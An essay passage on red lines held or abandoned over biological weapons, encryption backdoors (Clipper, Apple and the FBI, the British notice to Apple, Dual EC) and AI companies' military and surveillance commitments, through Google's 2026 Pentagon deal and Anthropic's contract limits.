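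Some of those secrets came out that September, when the New York Times reported on several biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, and the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said the purpose was defensive and therefore legal. Critics answered that the Convention bans equipment designed for delivering germ weapons and has no exception for studying it. The officials had a reasonable case, since a defender needs to know what an attack would involve, but Washington would hardly have accepted that explanation from the Soviet Union if it had been found doing the same things in secret.

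### The talks of 2025 and 2026

The State Department concluded in 2021 that Russia still had an offensive programme. Its annual compliance report in April 2025 also discussed China, North Korea and Iran. According to the Washington Times (2025), the report found that the Chinese military had continued biological research with possible military uses in 2024, partly with the help of AI. Such judgements deserve to be taken seriously after the Soviet case, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind them. The missile gap is also a warning against treating a rival's ability as proof of its intentions.

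Members of the Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics and December 2026 as its deadline. Its ninth session ended in August with a short procedural report while delegates were still revising the main text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). When the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the Convention still provided no way to verify compliance. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that he also warned that AI was making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons.

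### Scientists, the United States and the treaty

Many scientists bypassed the norm against biological weapons. No signer of the 1980s pledge is publicly known to have broken it, but the pledge had no force in the Soviet institutes, where thousands of people did the forbidden work, most of whom had never made such a promise. Pasechnik did more against the programme by revealing its secrets than he could have done by resigning. The Soviet Union could have replaced him, as the Manhattan Project could replace Rotblat, but it could not make the information secret again.

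The United States has kept its renunciation, with one clear breach. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that CIA officers had kept a small store of toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. The projects reported in 2001 were at the edge of what the Convention allows, but no evidence has emerged of a new American programme to make biological weapons for use. The promise has been fairly easy to keep, because the United States has nuclear weapons and its generals had never relied on biological ones.

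The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the day it took effect, while praising it in public. South Africa, also a member, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. Most of the treaty's nearly 190 members appear to have complied, although many never wanted such weapons. No state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1945, but this may owe more to the weapons' unpredictability than to the treaty.

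Meselson still thinks a treaty without verification is worth having. He learned from a former Soviet negotiator that when officials discuss starting a secret programme, such a treaty lets someone from the foreign ministry ask what will happen if other countries find out. If anyone asked that in Moscow around 1971, it led only to better concealment. The question mattered more after defectors revealed the programme, because Soviet and then Russian leaders wanted Western help and had to explain why their country had broken a treaty it had helped write.

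## Refusing to build a way into encryption

Cryptographers and technology firms refuse to build a hidden or guaranteed way for a government to read protected messages. This red line has been more durable, partly because anyone with enough skill can inspect published encryption software for weaknesses, whereas outsiders could not inspect Soviet laboratories.

A company can keep to this red line and still obey a warrant by handing over whatever it can already read. No founding document contains the line. Academics have mostly presented it as advice to legislators, while some firms have promised to follow it themselves. In September 2014 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote that Apple had never worked with any government to create a back door in its products or allowed access to its servers, "and we never will".

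Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company carrying the message cannot read it. Under key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the key and gives it to the police when a court allows it.

Software can check that a key is correct, but not whether the person using it is a detective or a foreign spy. In 2004 and 2005, intruders turned on the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

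### The Clipper chip

The NSA's voluntary review scheme covered academic papers but not products. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and the police could get both halves with legal authorisation. Using the chip would be voluntary, but officials hoped large government orders would make it the standard.

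In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype of the chip and found that a user could make it accept a false version of the data the police needed to find the key. The call would still be well encrypted, but the escrowed key would be useless. The NSA replied that anyone avoiding a wiretap would probably choose something simpler. That was true, but it was also a good argument against the chip, since criminals could buy a different product.

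Blaze's finding embarrassed the government, but weak demand probably did more to end Clipper. Few people wanted to buy a telephone to which the government held a key, and foreign buyers had even less reason to trust one. The administration tried other forms of escrow for several years and then gave up.

### Bernstein and the export rules

The American government also classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote a free encryption program called PGP, spent three years under criminal investigation after copies spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

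Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government could not require permission to publish it. A district judge agreed, and two of three appeal judges did too in May 1999.

The appeal court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's case, often cited as the one that freed encryption, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules and let people post encryption source code online after notifying officials. In a law professor's case that year, another appeal court held that the constitution protects source code.

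The lawsuits put pressure on the government, and so did American companies, which could freely export only weak encryption and feared losing customers to foreign competitors. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption created under these export rules, even though the rules had ended. This put ordinary users, including Americans, at risk.

### After 11 September

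The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave supporters of guaranteed access their best opportunity. Two days later, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law requiring makers of encryption products to give the government a way in. By mid-October he had dropped the idea. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed that month, widened surveillance in many ways but did not restrict encryption.

By 2001 banks and online shops depended on encryption, and an American law could not reach software written abroad. No evidence emerged that encryption had hidden the September 11 plot. The government also had other ways to get messages, and in October President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some communications in the United States without warrants. Researchers' refusal to build a way into encryption survived the start of the war, but it was not the only obstacle to the government reading people's messages.

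### "Keys Under Doormats"

The argument revived in 2014, when Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default. James Comey, the director of the FBI, objected that investigators were "going dark", meaning that they could no longer read evidence even with a warrant. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, answered in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Their case, which Neumann (2015) and the others condensed for a computing magazine under the same title, has five main premises:

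1. Good security increasingly depends on destroying keys. Many systems delete each key straight after use, so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Guaranteed access would reverse this practice.
2. Access makes systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to deploy and test the new features. Because the police would use them in secret, testing would be harder.
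3. Whoever stores the keys becomes a target. The police want data quickly, so nobody could keep the keys offline or split them among several holders, as engineers normally would with such valuable secrets.
4. Other governments will demand the same access. If Britain can require it of an American company, China can too, and nobody has explained who would decide which countries qualify.
5. Nobody has presented a concrete design that solves these problems.

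They concluded that legislators should reject any such requirement, though they had no objection to lawful surveillance as such.

Strong evidence supports the third premise. As Neumann and the others pointed out, Chinese hackers had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which Chinese agents the Americans were watching. The fifth premise is weaker, because the lack of a good design in 2015 does not prove that one is impossible.

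Comey said he wanted a "front door", with clear rules and court orders, and thought clever engineers could build one. Against the third premise, his side can point out that technology companies already guard extremely valuable keys, such as those that let a phone recognise a genuine software update. This is a serious reply, but a company uses an update key fairly rarely and under its own control, whereas thousands of police forces would want access to messages, often urgently.

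In 2018 two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed that messaging companies leave the encryption alone but silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. Nobody would need to store a master key, but the company would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and anyone who gained control of that function could listen too. Apple, Google and dozens of other companies, campaign groups and experts objected.

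The two sides also disagree about how much investigators have lost. The FBI warned in 1992 that within three years at most 40 per cent of its wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none, but this did not happen. In 2018 the bureau admitted that it had greatly overstated the number of phones it could not open, which it had put at nearly 7,800 for a single year. These errors are a reason to distrust its figures, but some crimes will go unsolved because of end-to-end encryption, which was rare in 1992 and now has billions of users. The scientists argue that guaranteed access would expose many more people to crime and espionage. They are probably right, though nobody can measure both harms.

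### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but did not know its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection and let the FBI try every combination.

Apple had already given investigators the older backups it held on its own servers. It refused to write the software the FBI wanted, arguing that a tool made for one phone would work on others and that this request would become a precedent for every later one. The FBI replied that it wanted help with only one phone. The phone had been used by a terrorist who was now dead, and the county government, which owned it, had consented, which made it unusually hard for Apple to win the public argument.

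An iPhone accepts only system software that carries Apple's digital signature, so the FBI could not just hire another programmer. That made Apple far harder to replace than a physicist at Los Alamos. But the FBI did not need Apple's software if it could find an existing flaw in the phone. The day before the court hearing in March, it said that an outside party had shown it a method. A week later it announced that it had got into the phone, and it dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the bureau had not fully explored its own options before going to court.

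Apple kept its promise, and the FBI got into the phone without its help. The FBI's method did much less harm than the software might have, because it relied on an existing flaw in certain models and required having the phone in hand. No appeals court decided whether the government could compel a company to write such software. In a drug case in New York that February, a different magistrate judge had ruled that it could not.

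### Britain's order to Apple

In 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that applies end-to-end encryption to most of what people store in iCloud, its online storage service. Users' devices generate and keep the keys, so Apple cannot read that data even if it receives a warrant.

The British government responded with a technical capability notice, a secret order under a 2016 law. *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of these notices as requiring companies to change their services so that the authorities can use their investigative powers. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off.

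Apple kept its promise as worded, because it withdrew a product instead of building a way in. British users still lost the protection, and Apple can again read much of what they store. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, observes that Apple appears in effect to have complied. Both descriptions are fair, since the promise covered what Apple would build and not what it would continue to sell. The loss was mostly limited to Britain. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), people elsewhere could still turn the feature on in late November 2026.

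The order also caused trouble between allies. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data, but in October the Financial Times reported that a new order covered British users.

For almost two years British ministers refused to say whether they had given Apple an order. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had done so and rejected the claim that saying so would harm national security. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. They have not yet considered whether the order is lawful. Apple and the campaign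 groups challenging the order expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

After the ruling, a government spokesperson compared reading someone's data with searching a home, and said such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is the strongest objection to a company setting limits on a democratic state, but secrecy about the order weakened it. When a member of Parliament asked about the order in 2026, the security minister would not answer, so the elected representatives who were supposed to hold the government to account could not debate it openly.

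### Scanning messages before encryption

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse, including in encrypted messages. A service that cannot read its users' messages can comply only by having the app check them on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption. Engineers call this client-side scanning.

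Supporters say this leaves the encryption intact. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity, considers the technology for matching known images effective and private. Opponents reply that a message is hardly protected if software inspects it before it leaves the phone, and that a government could later add other material to the list. Apple itself came close to building the kind of tool it had refused to give the FBI. In 2021 it announced a scheme for checking photos that users were about to upload to iCloud. Researchers soon found ways to produce false matches, and outside criticism led Apple to abandon the plan in 2022.

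Meredith Whittaker, president of the non-profit messaging service Signal, said in 2023 that it would "absolutely, 100% walk" out of Britain if a new law forced it to weaken its encryption. Signal has made similar threats in Europe. It has no shareholders and sells no phones, so it can make such threats more easily than Apple can.

The European proposal has since become narrower. In November 2025 EU governments dropped the duty to scan all private messages, though critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) thought it would still press companies to scan "voluntarily". An interim law adopted in July 2026 allows voluntary scanning until April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Negotiators had already provisionally agreed by June to exclude them from the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's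 Chat Control* (2026).

That agreement soon looked less secure. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, described a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the EU Council that would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December. Companies could still decline to scan under the Irish text, so Signal would have to choose between its promise and its European users only if scanning later became compulsory.

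### The Dual EC generator

People could argue about all these demands because they became public, but the worst known breach of the red line was secret and involved a company that had opposed Clipper.

Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make keys. Someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, even if the rest of the system is strong. The NSA promoted a method of generating these numbers called Dual EC, which NIST, the US standards agency, approved in 2006. Dual EC relied on fixed values whose origin nobody had properly explained.

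In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in a short conference talk that whoever chose those values could also have kept a secret that made the generator's output predictable. They stressed that they were not accusing anyone of doing so. Other cryptographers advised people not to use Dual EC, which was also slow, but NIST left it in the standard.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately created the weakness, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. That December, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with the security firm RSA, which made Dual EC the default in Bsafe, a widely used toolkit. Reuters relied on two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the division selling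 Bsafe had earned in the previous year, according to IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden NSA Scandal*.

In a statement published by GeekWire, RSA "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to use a generator it knew to be flawed. It said it had chosen the generator, Dual EC, in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in efforts to strengthen encryption. The denial covers what RSA knew and intended, but not whether the NSA paid it. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, noted that RSA stopped making Dual EC the default only after NIST withdrew its support in September 2013.

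In the 1990s RSA had campaigned under the slogan "Sink Clipper". If RSA knew what it was shipping, it broke its red line while still claiming to hold it. Otherwise it was careless, especially in the six years after the 2007 warning. The public evidence supports carelessness more firmly than knowledge, but the result for customers was the same.

A rival may then have used the same weakness. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, whose firewalls also used Dual EC, disclosed that someone had secretly altered its code. Researchers found that in 2012 the intruders had replaced one of Dual EC's fixed values, which would have let them read protected traffic by taking over an existing back door instead of building a new one. Bloomberg later reported that investigators linked the attack to Chinese hackers.

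RSA's reputation suffered somewhat. ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) noted that at least nine speakers withdrew from RSA's conference that year, although the event attracts more than 20,000 people. The NSA lost some of its influence over standards. *A Statement on Standardization* (Dunkelman, Luykx and Perrin, 2017) cited Dual EC in objecting to intelligence agencies' role in standards bodies. In 2018 an international committee declined to add two of the NSA's encryption methods to its standard for small devices.

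At a meeting in Copenhagen in May 2014, members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) unanimously adopted a resolution that "repudiates mass surveillance and the undermining of cryptographic solutions and standards" (IACR, 2014). Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, had proposed such a statement from the floor, according to the IACR's minutes. The resolution condemned what the NSA had done, but it did not commit members to refuse such work or penalize them for doing it.

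### Rogaway's charge

In a lecture published as *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) argued that his colleagues took too little responsibility for the effects of their work. He said that cryptography "rearranges power" by determining who can learn what about whom, yet most academics treated it as a set of mathematical puzzles. In his view, ordinary people had almost no private communication online, and few cryptographers saw that as their failure.

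As evidence, he compared two founding papers from the early 1980s. One, by David Chaum, proposed a way to hide who is writing to whom. The other, by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, gave a rigorous definition of secure encryption. Researchers cited the two about equally often, but the ten most influential papers that built on Chaum's appeared in entirely different places from the ten that built on Goldwasser and Micali's. The core of the field had pursued the mathematical work and left private messaging to others.

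Rogaway also counted the papers at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference, that acknowledged military funding. Of the papers that acknowledged outside American funding, under 15 per cent named the Defense Department from 2000 to 2010, and 65 per cent did from 2012 to 2015. He concluded that cryptographers should think twice before taking such money and should do research that makes mass surveillance harder.

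The figures show who funded the research, but not whether the funding changed what people studied. Some of Rogaway's own examples are evidence against a simple link between the two. The US Navy's research office helped fund the work that led to RSA's encryption method, which the NSA regarded as a threat, and military agencies also funded Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. His comparison of the two papers is better evidence that the field neglected a problem, though it does not establish why.

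Rogaway asked cryptographers to do more than refuse to build back doors. A cryptographer can refuse all her life and still do nothing to protect anyone's messages. The people who did most to give the public usable encryption were often programmers outside the universities, such as Zimmermann. Refusing to weaken encryption would have mattered much less if nobody had built encryption that people could use.

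### What kept the line in place

Publishing encryption designs made it riskier to hide a way into them. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem with Dual EC because NIST had published the design. But RSA kept shipping it for another six years after their discovery, so publication helps only if buyers heed what researchers find.

Systems that leave a firm unable to comply are a stronger defence. A company that holds its customers' keys has to decide about every demand, and a new chief executive can decide differently, but a company that never had the keys can truthfully say it has nothing to hand over. Anthropic had no such protection in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, so it had to keep refusing. A government can still order a company to change the design or stop offering it, as Britain showed.

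Companies had financial reasons both to refuse a way into their encryption and to accept one. Foreign customers would not buy products to which Washington held a key, so companies resisted Clipper and the export rules partly to protect sales. Apple advertises privacy as a reason to buy its phones. Yet RSA accepted a contract worth a small fraction of the value of its reputation for honesty, perhaps because it never expected anyone to find out.

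Courts contributed less than people often think. The most famous opinion in Bernstein's favour never became binding, the FBI dropped the San Bernardino case before the court ruled on Apple's challenge to the order, and the British tribunal has yet to decide the main question. But the lawsuits forced officials to explain themselves in public and gave companies time to organise.

Governments' own need for encryption probably mattered most in the long run. In most fields, fear of a rival pushes scientists to cross red lines, but with encryption it also gives the state a reason to respect one. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of several large telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, officials from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency advised Americans to use encrypted communications. The FBI still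 wanted access with a warrant, but it was now recommending products that made such access difficult.

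## Company principles on weapons and surveillance

Some makers of encryption designed products that left them unable to comply with a government's demand. By contrast, AI companies published their first promises about weapons and surveillance on a web page, and nothing else bound them to keep those promises.

A published principle is a company's statement of what it will not pursue. It guides the company's own staff, and the company can edit it without asking anyone. A contract term binds a customer, and neither side can change it alone. Usage policies, the rules customers accept when they sign up for a product, also bind customers, but the company usually keeps the right to rewrite them.

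Even a promise written into a contract is secure only while someone outside the company can enforce it. When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it agreed in writing not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). DeepMind's founders had asked for this promise, but after the sale they worked for Google. By 2025 Google was selling DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli armed forces.

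### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 thousands of its employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then said it would not renew the contract. Maven continued, and the software company Palantir took over much of the work.

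On 7 June 2018 Google published a set of AI principles, which listed four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy:

- Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury.
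- Surveillance tools that violate "internationally accepted norms".
- Anything with a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google called the principles "concrete standards" and said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles included no conditions for releasing Google from them, no penalty for breaking them, and no outside judge of whether Google had kept them. Google also reserved the right to adapt its approach as it learned.

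This wording may not even have ruled out Maven. Software that finds a truck in a video does not injure anyone, but it may "directly facilitate" injury if an officer then orders a strike on the truck. The surveillance exclusion was even looser, because states agree on few norms about spying.

The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have given up much. In December 2022 it won a share of a successor contract worth $9 billion, The Next Web noted. There is no public evidence that Google built AI for a weapon while the exclusions were in force, so it appears to have kept to this red line for more than six years.

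### OpenAI and Meta change their rules

In 2024 two of Google's competitors loosened their rules. OpenAI's usage policy had forbidden activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That January the company replaced this with a rule against using its service to harm people, which still mentioned weapons but not the military. The Intercept noticed the change within days. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

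OpenAI had therefore dropped its ban on military customers but kept its ban on weapons, so an army could use its models to draft a budget but not to design a missile. The new text was much less clear about tasks in between, such as summarising intelligence for officers who choose targets.

Meta's rules for Llama, its family of downloadable models, also forbade military use. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an older Llama model to handle military intelligence. Three days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The report probably did not cause the decision, because Meta had already lined up partners such as Lockheed Martin, which it could hardly have done in three days. But the report did make the decision easier to defend.

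Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama but made an exception for the United States, which it soon extended to close allies. The ban still applied to the Chinese army, which had ignored it. The rival-state argument had more evidence behind it here than usual, because people working for the rival were using Llama. But they could use it because Meta had published the model's weights, and opening Llama to the Pentagon did not change that. Meta dismissed the Chinese version as outdated.

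### What Google removed in 2025

Google deleted all four exclusions on Tuesday 4 February 2025. They were still on its website the previous Thursday, according to Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*.

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post that does not mention weapons or surveillance. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had published common rules for it. They also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should win, and said that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security.

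Google's revised principles kept the commitment to stay consistent with international law and human rights. They also kept the 2018 rule that any AI project's likely benefits must substantially outweigh its risks. But the old exclusions on weapons and surveillance had applied regardless of the benefits. Without those exclusions, Google could take on weapons work if it judged the benefits large enough.

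Hassabis told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always required the benefits to outweigh the harm substantially. The 2018 text included that requirement, but it also included the exclusions that Google had since deleted. Google withdrew its red lines on weapons and surveillance rather than breaking them, since it changed the public text before it took the work that tested them. However, it worded the announcement to avoid drawing attention to the withdrawal.

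In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis gave two reasons for the change. One was that capable models, including Chinese ones, were now widely available. The other was that "Western democratic values are under threat", so Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited". He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them.

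These reasons do not explain why Google had to drop its exclusion of weapons. Hassabis gave defences against cyber and biological attacks as examples of what Google was suited to, but the 2018 principles had never forbidden that work. The wide availability of AI suggests that Google could not keep it out of armies by refusing to sell it, but also that the American armed forces could manage without Google.

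### Gemini on classified networks

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. Documents the Intercept sued to obtain show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). By the end of that year Pentagon staff were using Google's Gemini models on unclassified systems. Google then negotiated to extend their use to classified networks, where the armed forces plan missions and choose targets.

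On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse a classified military AI contract with the Pentagon. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that over 20 of them were directors or vice-presidents. Their main fears were lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They wanted Google to reject all classified work because otherwise such uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google signed the agreement at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

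Google has not published the agreement, and by September the government had not released it to the Intercept. The known wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) repeats the main clauses. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for weapons that act autonomously, unless humans suitably oversee and control it. Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

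| | 2018 principles | 2025 principles | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not build AI whose main purpose is to injure people | No exclusion | AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | Google will not build AI for surveillance that violates international norms | No exclusion | AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
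| Who judges a particular use | Google | Google | The government, within the law |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not" is weaker than "shall not" or "will not", as Transformer reported in *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Contracts normally use the stronger words to create a duty. Bullock and other experts concluded that the clause places no obligation on the Pentagon that Google could enforce. He also thought the terms were weaker than those OpenAI had accepted weeks earlier, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

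The clause would leave wide gaps even if it were binding. It covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not protect people outside the United States, whom the 2018 exclusion had included. The words about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause would allow mass surveillance that a human oversees. Under current American law, the government can buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, so much of what critics call mass surveillance is already a lawful purpose.

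Google's spokesperson said the company was proud to support national security and gave logistics, translation and the defence of critical infrastructure as examples. Google considered it responsible to provide access to its ordinary commercial models on industry-standard terms. It also said it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Pentagon officials say they want neither. As long as they mean it, Google gives up nothing by supporting the consensus, but it has no way to enforce it if they change their minds.

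Google's 2018 principles might not have prevented this agreement, because Gemini's principal purpose is plainly not to injure people, even if an army uses it that way. But they would at least have required Google to ask how the Pentagon was going to use its models, and under the terms Google has now accepted, it may never know.

### Why staff pressure failed the second time

Google did not give way to employee protest in 2026. Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) gives most of the reasons. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was following the industry. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. In 2018, by contrast, Google could leave Maven and lose little more than a contract initially worth about $9 million.

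Employees also had less power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened them and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest. Google never told staff that it was negotiating the agreement or had signed it, and some employees did not know about the letter against it. About 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, nearly 5 per cent of the workforce. About 1,000 eventually signed the 2026 letter, roughly half of one per cent of a workforce that had more than doubled. The low number of signatures was probably as much a result of these changes as a separate cause of the defeat.

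In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), researcher Alex Turner explains that he did not expect Google to care if a hundred engineers resigned, but thought it could not easily replace a few stars. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to intervene. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in court, but Turner saw no sign that he ever threatened to leave over Google's own negotiations. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and a review body. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment.

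Turner's theory was plausible but went untested, because nobody that senior is known to have made the threat. Dean left in August 2026 to found a company, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and has not publicly connected his departure with the agreement. Others did resign over the agreement, including Turner and a director of Android security. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which two more DeepMind researchers said in October that they had left over military work. A colleague who stayed said that early-career people could fill the vacancies.

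The 2018 protest had one lasting effect. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had walked away once before, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes.

### The case for serving a democracy's armed forces

Google's defenders can argue that the employees who objected to military work were wrong, however much leverage they had. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that working with governments on national security "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Democracies need armies, and voters can remove the people who command them, whereas nobody elected Google's executives or engineers. Defenders can add that better analysis of drone footage might save civilians whom a tired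 analyst would have mistaken for fighters, and that if careful companies refuse such work, the Pentagon will buy from less careful ones.

This is a good argument for working with the armed forces, which Google had never promised not to do, but a weaker one for accepting any lawful use. These networks are secret, so voters cannot judge what happens on them. The government is also the first to decide what is lawful. Turner cites the American strikes on boats off Venezuela, which the Pentagon called legal and which by his count had killed 215 people by late June 2026. Legislators could set more democratic limits than a company could, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) found that they had not done so by the time Google signed.

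A company that declines one use does not overrule an elected government either, because the government can go to another supplier. Turner argues that even someone who thinks democracies must have military AI to survive could supply it for some purposes, such as missile defence, and refuse others. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. Google would then have had to turn down the deal, two months after the government's treatment of Anthropic had shown how it might respond.

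## Contract limits and a government at war

Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful" use of its models two months before Google accepted such use of its own. Anthropic already sold its AI to the Pentagon under contract limits, which are terms that forbid the armed forces from using a supplier's product for named purposes. It would not remove the last two limits.

A company can try several ways to keep its model out of weapons that choose their own targets. It can write a ban into the contract, which applies even where the law would allow such weapons. It can have the customer promise to obey existing law. That gives the company grounds to end the contract if the customer breaks the law, but it forbids nothing new, and a government customer may be able to change the rules. Or the company can run a technical safeguard, such as a filter on its own servers that blocks forbidden requests. A filter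 can work even if the customer ignores the contract, but only if the requests pass through those servers and the filter detects them.

Anthropic relied on a ban. OpenAI, which took up the Pentagon's business as Anthropic lost it, relied mostly on existing law and technical safeguards.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes what followed in detail. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for these customers, and by January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon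 had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

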